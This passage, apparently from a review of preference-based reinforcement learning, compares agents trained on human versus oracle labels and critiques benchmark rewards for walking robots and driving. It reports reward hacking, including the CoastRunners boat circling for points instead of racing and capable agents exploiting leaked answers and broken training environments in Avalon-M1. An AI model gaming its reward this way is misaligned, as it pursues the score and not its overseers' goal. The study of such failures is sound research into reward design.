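Metcalf and colleagues published a far more careful comparison in 2024. It used three DeepMind Control Suite tasks in which a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run. Fifty crowd workers judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The policies received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000, and then continued training until step 500,000. Every average covers ten runs, which makes this much stronger evidence than the single runs of 2017.

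Their score is the normalised return, with both policies at the same stage of training:

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
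| Whole run | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

After the first round, policies trained on human labels did better than those trained on oracle labels on all three tasks. That advantage disappeared over the rest of the labelling period. After labelling ended, the policies trained on human labels did worse, especially on standing.

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because the crowd and the oracle labeled the same clips, whereas later each policy generated its own. The walker was still mostly flailing. The oracle picked a winner in every pair, since two clips almost never have exactly the same return, and its labels carried the same weight whatever the margin. The crowd called some pairs a tie. Metcalf and colleagues think these weaker preferences are what helped, which is plausible because a tie does not train the learned reward to rank one clip of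 flailing above another.

The early lead is easy to overstate because both those policies and the reference policy had trained for only about 30,000 of 500,000 steps. A value of 1.01 on the running task means that the human-label policy matched a reference policy that had barely begun to learn.

Higher agreement with the oracle did not bring the policies' scores closer together either. The crowd's first-round labels matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet the policies' scores were closest on running. (The oracle never declared a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch.) Training on only the 100 pairs on which the workers agreed most with each other gave 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. Pairs with near-unanimous answers are probably the obvious ones, which provide little information about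 how a reward should rank two behaviours that are close.

The late shortfall is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people cannot guide the policy as well once its behaviour resembles the target. The remaining differences look small but still affect the return. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar loss of detail on Q\*bert, where the reward learned from human labels did not reliably distinguish covering one tile from covering two over short stretches. The gap also opened after the last round of labels, when the learned reward no longer changed and the policy was reaching behaviour that nobody had judged. Freezing the reward may therefore have contributed, but it can't be the whole cause, because the oracle-label policies kept improving under the same freeze.

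But the crowd's answers suggest that workers could still tell the clips apart. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement among the workers by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. On the standing task, workers agreed strongly about most pairs by the eighth round, yet this was the task where the crowd matched the oracle least and its policies ended furthest behind. Careless clicking is a poor explanation for this, because if each of 50 workers independently chose the right clip only 60% of the time, the majority would still be right about nine times in ten. It seems more likely that the workers shared a standard that differed from the task reward, or that they all missed the same thing.

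The walking task hints at how a shared labelling standard can affect a policy. The policy trained on human labels to walk actually ran, as one published frame shows it with both feet off the ground. (Metcalf and colleagues add that their running policy may have walked.) Metcalf and colleagues took the walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who told labellers to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and to break ties by how high the centre was. The instructions didn't require the robot to keep a foot on the ground. The labellers followed them, and the policy learned the behaviour their labels favoured. The human-label policies averaged 0.80 on this task after the final round, but that average doesn't show that one of them was running.

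### Crowd labels on recorded behaviour

In the experiments so far, the labels also affected the agent's later behaviour, and therefore which clips were compared. Offline training avoids this because the data are fixed. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 paid crowd workers for recorded behaviour in dozens of tasks, and trained policies on these labels, on oracle labels and on the task reward.

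For simulated locomotion they tried three offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of network for the learned reward, a plain feed-forward network and a transformer, which takes the history of the segment into account. The scores below average nine datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Algorithm | Reward network | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
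|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Plain | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Plain | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Plain | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the most consistent of the three algorithms, the choice between human and oracle labels made almost no difference. With TD3BC, policies trained on oracle labels scored 23 points higher than those trained on human labels under one network and 8 points lower under the other. Each score comes from only three runs, and some results varied greatly between runs. Still, an experimenter who tried only one combination could have reported a large advantage for either kind of label, depending on the combination.

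Policies trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on oracle labels on each of five Atari games, a result Yuan and colleagues call consistent. The lead was smaller than the spread between runs on Boxing, Enduro and Pong, but substantial on Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Q\*bert (about 11,300 against 8,200), two of the games on which human labels had failed in 2017 and 2018. The recordings came from partly trained agents, so the crowd workers saw reasonably competent play from the start, whereas the earlier labellers had begun with random play or early attempts. That may be why the result reversed, although the learning algorithm and the labelling procedure had also changed.

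Yuan and colleagues showed the workers five examples with an expert's analysis, and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy on a small sample that experts (the authors) had also judged. In a test on a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. This is good quality control, but it makes the labels less useful for learning what people want, because it removes workers who disagree with the researchers along with those who are careless. The "crowd labels" in the table are therefore closer to the researchers' opinions than to the crowd's.

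Unlike the locomotion scores, the driving scores are success rates, which are separate from the task reward that produced the oracle labels. The researchers repeatedly adjusted that reward's eight terms, which include a penalty of 40 for a collision and a bonus of 20 for arriving. Averaged over three scenarios, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time, those trained directly on the task reward 70%, and those trained on oracle labels 63%. Most of the crowd's lead over the oracle comes from the left turn across a junction, where crowd labels reached 70% and oracle labels 52%. In one published example of that turn, the policy trained on crowd labels stops behind a waiting car and then completes the turn, while the policy trained on the task reward hits the car. In the other two scenarios, training on the task reward beat crowd labels (71% against 62%, and 85% against 80%).

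The more recent *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) compares human judgement with hand-written reward shaping. It used feedback from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three visual games, for five or ten minutes per game, and continuously adjusted a rating as they watched. Ji and Chen turned the ratings into preferences by comparing only moments within the same five seconds, and counted small differences as ties. They kept the comparisons short because ratings were inconsistent over longer periods, when very similar behaviour could get a high rating at one point and a low one at another. Ji and Chen's explanation is that people praise an agent for trying early on and later expect results, although inattention would also make the ratings inconsistent.

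They fitted a separate reward to each person's preferences, and in a second version let the 50 learned rewards vote on each pair. On two games, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, they could compare the results with a dense reward that experts had designed from distances and the area explored. The voting version beat the expert reward on both games. The individual version did well with the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, but with all 50 it fell slightly below an older method on Find Treasure. The study had no oracle labels, so it doesn't settle whether human labels beat oracle labels. It does show that pooled human judgements can supply better intermediate rewards than at least one expert formula. Pooling requires much more feedback, since each voting reward draws on 50 people rather than one.

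If people do shift from praising effort to demanding results, the shift would suit the agent, which needs rewards for partial progress early in training and should stop receiving them later. However, a single reward function fitted to all the labels has to give the same behaviour the same value at every stage. It averages the early and late standards, so it may reward half-finished behaviour for too long.

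### Telling a labelling error from a different goal

When human labels produce a lower task score than oracle labels, the labelers may have made mistakes, or they may have accurately labeled a preference for something the task reward doesn't measure. The backflip students' disagreement with the experts is ambiguous in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues list mislabelling and a mismatch between the person's goal and the game score as separate sources of error.

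The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of mislabelling by flipping a fraction of the oracle's answers and retraining. They estimated the annotators' error rate at 5% to 10%. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. On this evidence, random mistakes explain part of the poor result on Montezuma's Revenge but little of the poor results on Pong and Breakout, which the annotators' fondness for hitting the ball explains better. However, the researchers don't explain how they decided that an answer was an error. If they counted every answer that disagreed with the game score, the error rate includes cases where the annotator wanted something else.

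The task score alone can't resolve this, however precisely anyone measures it. Metcalf and colleagues' figure of 0.60 on standing is what one would expect if the crowd labelled badly, and equally what one would expect if it labelled well by a standard of its own. The two explanations differ in what people would think of the finished policies. That suggests a crossed design. Train one policy on human labels and another on oracle labels, with the same algorithm and the same number of labels, over several runs each. Then score both policies twice, once by the task reward and once by people who compare the behaviour without knowing which policy produced it. There are four possible outcomes:

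| Task reward is higher for | People prefer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle-label policy | Oracle-label policy | The human labels were a poor record of what people wanted |
| Oracle-label policy | Human-label policy | People have a different goal from the task reward |
| Human-label policy | Human-label policy | The goals largely agree, and human labels were easier to learn from |
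| Human-label policy | Oracle-label policy | People judge short clips and finished behaviour by different standards |

Ant and Enduro probably belong in the third row, because the labellers' advice seems to have helped the agent towards the same goal as the task reward. The left turn might too, if success rate replaced the task reward. Pong and Breakout are candidates for the first row, despite the annotators' different priorities. Few people would say they wanted an agent to drop the ball on purpose. The annotators valued hitting the ball as a step towards winning, but the learned reward made hitting it the goal. Standing could be in either of the first two rows.

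The judges, or at least some of them, should be different people from the labellers, because a labeller may recognise and favour habits that their own answers encouraged. They should see whole episodes, since a clip of a second or two can't reveal a loop. They also need a plain statement of the goal that doesn't repeat the labelling instructions. Judges told to prefer the robot that moves furthest to the right, for example, would approve of a walker that runs. Including a third policy, trained directly on the task reward, would show whether people object to the reward itself or only to the policy the algorithm learned from the oracle's labels.

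The experiments above include parts of this design. Metcalf and colleagues trained both kinds of policy but scored them only by the task reward, apart from looking at a few frames. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to judge finished behaviour blind, but in a separate experiment on how human-like a walker looked, which had no oracle-label policy for comparison. All five correctly picked the walker that the system had set to be most human-like.

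Even with the full design, the first row needs careful interpretation. People might prefer the oracle-label policy because it is more competent, even if they want something that the task reward leaves out. For example, they will prefer a walker that stands firmly in a slightly wrong posture to one that has the right posture but keeps falling over. To check for this, researchers can repeat the comparison with more human labels. If people then prefer the human-label policy while its task score stays lower, the extra labels have removed the errors and the remaining difference is in goals.

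## What is wrong with the task rewards that benchmarks use?

The designers of benchmark rewards needed tasks that an algorithm could learn in a reasonable time and a number for comparing algorithms. A reward can serve both purposes without describing everything people want from the behaviour. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues thought the difference between the rewards and what people want was large enough to alter the standard tasks before testing whether an agent could learn them from human preferences.

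On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties, which viewers can't see, because these made the standard rewards "not good representatives of human preferences". They also stopped episodes from ending early. Normally an episode ends when the robot falls over, and this rule reveals part of the goal. Suppose a hopping robot receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. That reward contains no information about hopping, yet the robot will learn to stay up, because it receives no more reward after a fall. With −1 at every step, it would learn to fall as soon as possible. They replaced the rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of postures, which the agent had to learn from the labels. On the Atari games, they didn't tell the agent when it had lost a life or when the game was over. They also blacked out the score, the count of enemy ships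 in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the task rewards didn't always match the labelling instructions. For Reacher, they instructed labellers to rank an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance from the target above one that was near it for a while and far from it for a while. But they describe the robot rewards as linear in distances, positions and velocities. Under a linear reward, an arm that spends half the clip 2 cm from the target and half 10 cm away receives the same total as one that stays 6 cm away.

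### A walking reward, term by term

Ant, the four-legged robot on which human labels beat oracle labels in 2017, has a typical locomotion reward. The Farama Foundation maintains the current version in Gymnasium, the successor to the software that Christiano and colleagues used. The documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Ant*, gives four terms, which with the default weights come to

$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.5\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F \rVert^2$$

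| Term | What it measures | Range per step |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy bonus, 1 | The height of the torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 m | 0 or 1 |
| Forward reward, $v_x$ | Speed to the right, in metres per second | No fixed limit |
| Control cost, $0.5\lVert a \rVert^2$ | The squares of eight motor commands, each between −1 and 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Contact cost, $0.0005\lVert F \rVert^2$ | The squares of the contact forces and torques on 13 body parts, each limited to ±1 | 0 to about 0.04 |

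The stated goal is to coordinate the legs so that the robot moves forward. But an ant that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 from the healthy bonus alone. An ant that walks at 1 metre per second with every motor at half strength receives $1 + 1 - 0.5 \times 8 \times 0.25 = 1$ per step, or about 1,000 in total. If it walks at half that speed with the motors still at half strength, it gets 500. This reward therefore ranks a slow walker below a robot that never moves, and hardly anyone who wanted a walking robot would agree with that ranking. The fault matters less for faster robots because the speed term outweighs the others. An ant moving at 5 metres per second with the same motor strength collects 5,000.

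The healthy bonus makes the task easier to learn, since an agent that stays up has more chance to discover walking. The health test checks only the height of the torso and that the simulation hasn't produced infinite values. It doesn't check which way up the torso is, so an ant on its back can pass if its torso is at least 20 cm off the ground. This may be why the labellers' preference for an upright robot helped more than the built-in bonus in 2017, although Christiano and colleagues used an older version of the task and had changed how episodes end.

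The weight on the control cost determines how the reward trades speed against effort, and users can change it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the announcement of the current version, recommends starting at 0 for a new robot and raising the weight as needed. Its examples use 0.001 for one four-legged robot and 0.05 for another. Part of that fiftyfold difference may reflect how the motors take commands, but the recommendation suggests that people choose the weight by trial and error.

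The reward has also changed between versions. Before version 5, the code gave the healthy bonus even when the ant was unhealthy. Anyone who had switched off early termination, as Christiano and colleagues did, would have had a constant bonus that did not reward staying up. Users also reported in a GitHub issue, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the contact forces were always zero with version 2.0 of the physics simulator, so the same task had different rewards on different installations. At today's settings, the penalty for contact forces can change Ant's return by at most about 39 points in 1,000 steps. The faulty bonus is more serious because it can change what the agent learns.

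Constants chosen for one robot can also break the reward for another. *PhySA* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, reused a bonus from Gymnasium's humanoid that requires a height of at least 1.1 m. The new robot, a Unitree G1, stands 0.793 m tall, so it never qualified and lost 10 points at every step. As with the hopping robot, a constant penalty like this favors falling if a fall ends the episode. After the researchers corrected the height requirement, the robot earned the bonus on 94.1% of steps, but the hoped-for improvement in smoothness was still not statistically significant. The mistake therefore can't fully explain the negative result.

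### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from 19 publications and wrote to researchers to fill in missing details. They studied ten of the publications closely and developed eight sanity checks that anyone can apply to a reward without training an agent on it, or with only a look at agents that others have trained:

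| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Two trips come out in the opposite order from the one people agree on | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 failed |
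| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases; one mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until their agent did well | All 8 whose authors described the process |
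| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, ending rules or step length | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failure on the other four as a warning.

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of nine rewards gave the car that crashes a higher return, though one of the seven is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Usually, the car collects more reward on the way than the crash subtracts. In the original reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, Knox and colleagues list 1 point per metre of progress and a penalty of at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A crash also ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, but it still earns more than the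 parked car.

The risk check adds a third trip, on which the car arrives safely. It asks what probability of arrival, $p$, would make driving and staying parked equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here $G$ is the return. Suppose that arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. These numbers pass the preference check, since crashing comes last. But the equation becomes $0 = 10p - 50(1-p)$, so $p = 5/6$, and driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If every trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the threshold is one crash every 55 km (five complete trips and half of another). For the threshold to be one crash every million kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be about a million.

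The reward in Yuan and colleagues' driving task includes 20 for arriving and −40 for a collision. If these were its only terms and staying parked earned 0, driving would earn more on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in three ended in a crash. The reward's six other terms would change that threshold.

All nine rewards that Knox and colleagues tested would allow a car to crash more often than their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even the strictest would allow 2,000 times as many crashes over the same distance. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies a crash rate for teenagers by a risk factor of 37 from another study, but even a large error in it would not bring any of the rewards up to the drunk teenager's level of safety.

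One defence of low crash penalties is that under a realistic penalty, an unskilled agent would do best by staying parked, and so would never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by starting from a better policy, or by raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. The defence justifies a low penalty during training, but not when evaluating the trained agent. Of the eight closely studied driving papers with shaped rewards, only three reported the return, and most compared policies by other measures. Preference-based papers that score locomotion by return rely more heavily on the training reward than these driving papers did.

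### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Rewards are commonly designed by trial and error, as the driving researchers designed theirs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their latest reward. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards this way for a task small enough to check the answers exactly.

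The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible, so a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise is already perfectly good. All the available algorithms could learn from it.

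The participants came from four American research universities, mostly as PhD students. They had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A place in the top ten earned them an extra $10. Two of their rewards look like this beside the task's own measure:

| State | Task measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
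| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst. This ranking is sensible for single moments, but the agent adds up rewards over time. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, because the agent can collect 0.3 repeatedly by staying at the water, whereas on the way to the food it may become thirsty and start losing 1 per step.

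Participant 23's reward works when the food and water are in neighbouring corners but fails when they are in opposite ones. On the smaller of the two grids in the study, the distance between them ranges from three to nine steps. The agent's chance of becoming thirsty on the way is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, over three steps and 61% over nine. The participant said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

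Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least one placement of the food and water. Booth and colleagues found that 83% had chosen reward values by how good each state seemed, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although the task didn't need it. Benchmark designers have more than an hour, and many have more experience than these participants, but they work on tasks with far more than four states, where nobody can compute the best policy to check the reward against it.

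Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real task. They did this with the algorithm's discount factor set to 0.99 and again with it set to 0.8. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means complete agreement and about 0 means the rankings are unrelated. With a set of 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of algorithms.

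Each score averages only ten training runs, and noise in the scores would push tau towards zero even if the same rewards were best everywhere, but noise isn't the whole explanation. One reward seemed to work very well with the algorithm DDQN (a score of 232,055) and hardly at all with another, A2C (107). In 30 further runs, the 90% intervals were roughly 95,000 to 183,000 for DDQN and −29,000 to 59,000 for A2C. The difference shrank, as one would expect after picking out an extreme case, but the intervals didn't overlap.

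The participants' choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easier placements, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

If a benchmark's designers tuned its reward for one algorithm and the reference policy is trained with another, that policy may perform badly. The normalised return will then make the preference-trained agent look better than it should. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining one reward to state the problem and another, treated as a setting of the algorithm, to help the agent learn.

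### Can a flawed reward still rank policies correctly?

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known failure of a benchmark score. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress. It had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to how people specify a task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. If returns were normalised by this agent's score, an agent that had learned from human labels to finish the race would have had a return below 1.

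OpenAI also says that imperfect measures often work well, which is the best defense of benchmark rewards. A score only has to correctly rank the policies that researchers actually compare. Ant's reward ranks a very slow walker below a robot that stands still, but that hardly matters if every algorithm in the comparison produces a fast runner. Likewise, the CoastRunners score may have ranked agents sensibly until one of them learned to circle in the lagoon for points.

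Whether the reply holds depends on the task and on how good the agents have become. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports that, among the controllers without a prescribed gait, the two that best followed commanded speeds moved poorly when the researchers looked at them. That score measured speed-following rather than return, but it failed among the highest-scoring policies, and the reply depends on a score being reliable for such policies.

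Researchers could test the reply by applying Knox and colleagues' preference check to real policies. They would collect policies from several algorithms and stages of training, have people compare whole episodes, and measure how closely the people's ranking matches the ranking by return. Ten policies give 45 pairs. If the two rankings agree on 40 pairs and disagree on 5, Kendall's tau is $(40 - 5)/45 = 0.78$. Even with this high overall agreement, all five disagreements could fall among the six pairs formed by the top four policies. The reward would then separate those four from the rest but rank them in nearly reverse order. A claim of a small improvement over the previous best method depends on ranking the top policies correctly, so researchers should report agreement on those six pairs separately.

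*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes testing a reward by comparing the preferences it implies with a person's preferences between distributions of behaviour, such as the range of episodes that a policy produces. The result depends on how reliable the person's answers are. *ROOT* (2026) takes a simpler step for Hopper and HalfCheetah, two standard simulated robots, by reporting a score based on speed and survival next to a separate rating of posture and coordination. Three AI models rate the robots from video, so agreement between the score and the ratings wouldn't show that people agree with either.

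A reward that passes a test once may fail it later, because better algorithms find behaviour that earlier policies never reached. *Avalon-M1* (2026) is a system of language-model agents whose developers checked its training environments before a run, but found that increasingly capable agents trying to maximise reward were a more revealing test. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, for faults that included leaked answers and broken tasks. Most of these tasks were unlike robot control, and not every fix concerned a reward. But according to Farama Foundation's announcement, current algorithms can solve even the hardest of its standard robot tasks, so an agreement test on policies from a few years ago may be weak evidence about the ones researchers compare now.

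## How does the choice of score change which algorithm looks best?

A flawed task reward doesn't distort a comparison between algorithms if it misjudges them all equally. This is unlikely in preference-based reinforcement learning, because the same reward often supplies the labels, guides the choice of settings and provides the final score, and some algorithms gain more from this than others. The clearest ranking reversals followed changes to the benchmarks themselves and involved agents trained on the task reward. In one experiment, replacing oracle labels with human ones changed the order of three preference-based methods, although the lead under oracle labels was small enough to be due to chance.

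Other reversals in the ranking of algorithms are plausible for three reasons, but the evidence doesn't show that they have happened. Training on some recorded datasets produces good scores with almost any reward. Return, success rate and human preference can each favour a different policy. Researchers also tune algorithms using the ground-truth return, which the algorithms are supposed to work without.

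### Labels that suit the standard model

Oracle labels compare summed rewards, so an algorithm that assumes labels are made this way is guaranteed to be right. People may instead judge by regret or by one memorable moment, but a test with oracle labels can't penalise an algorithm for ignoring this.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the assumption with a looser one. They give each step of a segment a weight $w_t$ and let its reward depend on everything that happened earlier in the segment:

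$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t\, \hat r^2_t}$$

The standard model is the special case in which every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot walks well for three steps and then flips over, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2, while another plods along at 0.2 per step. The sums are 1 and 0.8, so the standard model slightly favours the robot that flips. If the weights for the first clip are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and those for the second are all 0.25, the totals become −1.1 and 0.2, and the probability of preferring the first clip falls from 55% to 21%. (The standard model could reproduce this one choice by making the flip's reward more negative, but it can't make the value of a step depend on what came before.)

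Kim and colleagues labelled the data themselves by comparing three-second clips of recorded behaviour. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset, which took ten minutes or less for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. They then trained policies with the offline algorithm IQL. The tasks were AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze; locomotion with the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d; and lifting a cube or moving a can with a robot arm. They compared their transformer with the standard model and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that uses history but weights every step equally. Each figure below averages four datasets, with eight runs on each. The arm scores are success rates, and the others are normalised so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

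| Task | Labels | Standard model | LSTM | Transformer | Trained on task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| | Oracle | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| | Oracle | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| | Oracle | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | |

On locomotion, the LSTM scores highest with oracle labels and the transformer with human labels. The LSTM's lead depends on one Hopper dataset, where it averaged 86 and the transformer 39, with standard deviations between runs of about 38 and 30. Without that dataset, the transformer scores highest with both kinds of label. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the LSTM's overall lead with oracle labels is only a little more than one standard error.

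The change in the standard model's position is better supported. On locomotion, it finished half a point behind the transformer with oracle labels and 21 points behind with human labels. Anyone who had tested only with oracle labels would have concluded that the transformer wasn't worth using for these robots. However, every run on a dataset used the same labels, so the spread between runs doesn't reflect how much the scores would vary if different pairs had been labeled.

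On AntMaze with oracle labels, the standard model scored only 26.3 while the transformer scored 50.0, even though the standard model's assumption about how the labels arose was correct and the transformer's extra flexibility was unnecessary for fitting them. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history gives a better-shaped reward. Whatever the reason, the advantage that oracle labels give the standard model can be smaller than other differences between the methods.

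Kim and colleagues also measured how often their own labels agreed with the oracle's, and describe disagreement as quite high on every task. In one example the oracle prefers an ant that is nearer the goal but has flipped onto its back. They conclude that testing with scripted teachers can mislead. Yet they score their AntMaze and locomotion policies by the task reward, citing the labellers' expertise in robotics and reinforcement learning. If experts often disagree with the task reward, their expertise is a weak reason to grade by it. The choice is defensible only if the disagreements are about how to judge a short clip and not about what the robot should achieve.

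They checked the scores on the four AntMaze datasets with a human evaluation of 40 trials. They judged the trials themselves, comparing anonymised trajectories from two agents and skipping pairs in which both had failed equally. They preferred the transformer's agents to those of either baseline, which matches the order by task score. However, they had also labelled the training data. They also didn't compare the transformer's agents with agents trained on the task reward, so we can't tell from this result whether people would have preferred the agents that scored 58.8 to those that scored 49.4. They didn't repeat the evaluation on locomotion, where the order had changed.

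(A separate demonstration had no task score at all. With 300 human labels, the transformer taught Hopper to do a double backflip, while a reward based only on the current state and action failed. Counting rotations requires memory.)

In another comparison, one of three methods did much worse with oracle labels than with human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that does not learn a reward. It trains a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then moves the policy's actions towards those in the preferred segment and away from those in the other. On six locomotion datasets with human labels, this method averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the Preference Transformer combined with IQL and 62.2 for the Preference Transformer combined with CQL. With oracle labels, the first two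 results changed little and the CQL combination dropped sharply.

The order stayed the same because the CQL combination was already last. But Kim and colleagues' locomotion baselines had moved in the opposite direction, scoring higher with oracle labels than with human ones. So no fixed correction can convert a method's score with oracle labels into its score with human labels.

### Datasets that hardly need a reward

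A good score normally suggests that the agent learned a good reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on the recorded behaviour in D4RL. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained an offline algorithm called Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR) on the result. Some of their scores, averaged over three runs:

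| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert policy | 572 | 617 | 428 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 2.5% |
| Maze2D, small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 87% |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 86% |

Degradation is the drop in score from replacing the true reward with the best uninformative alternative, as a share of the gap between the true-reward score and the worst alternative's score. On HalfCheetah, the true reward scores 4096 and the best uninformative alternative scores 3984. The worst alternative scores −286, apparently from a random policy, so the degradation is $(4096 - 3984)/(4096 + 286) = 2.5\%$. Degradation was below 20% on 12 of the 17 datasets.

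With a reward of zero everywhere, AWR reduces to behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Imitating a competent robot gives a decent score, but imitation doesn't help in Maze2D, where the recorded ball travels to one random place after another and the test is to reach a particular target.

This matters for comparisons between preference-based methods. Shin and colleagues used oracle labels to test five ways of choosing which pairs to label, scoring each on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is AWR with the true reward. On the Hopper expert data the five methods scored 69, 93, 94, 100 and 122. On the same scale, the average reward from the table above works out at

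$$100 \times \frac{617.2 - 18.3}{571.7 - 18.3} \approx 108$$

where 18.3 is the random policy's score. A reward that is the same everywhere would have come second in a field of six. On the medium maze, the same calculation puts it below zero, while the five methods scored between 44 and 86. (The average reward isn't quite empty of information on Hopper, because its episodes end at a fall.)

Shin and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data where uninformative rewards fail. They also ran a pilot with six people on the medium maze, where their best method for choosing pairs scored 122.6. A constant reward scores about 31 on that maze and the true reward scores 134.6, so most of the agent's performance must have come from the participants' labels. On the Hopper data, a score this close to the true reward's would be little evidence that the labels helped.

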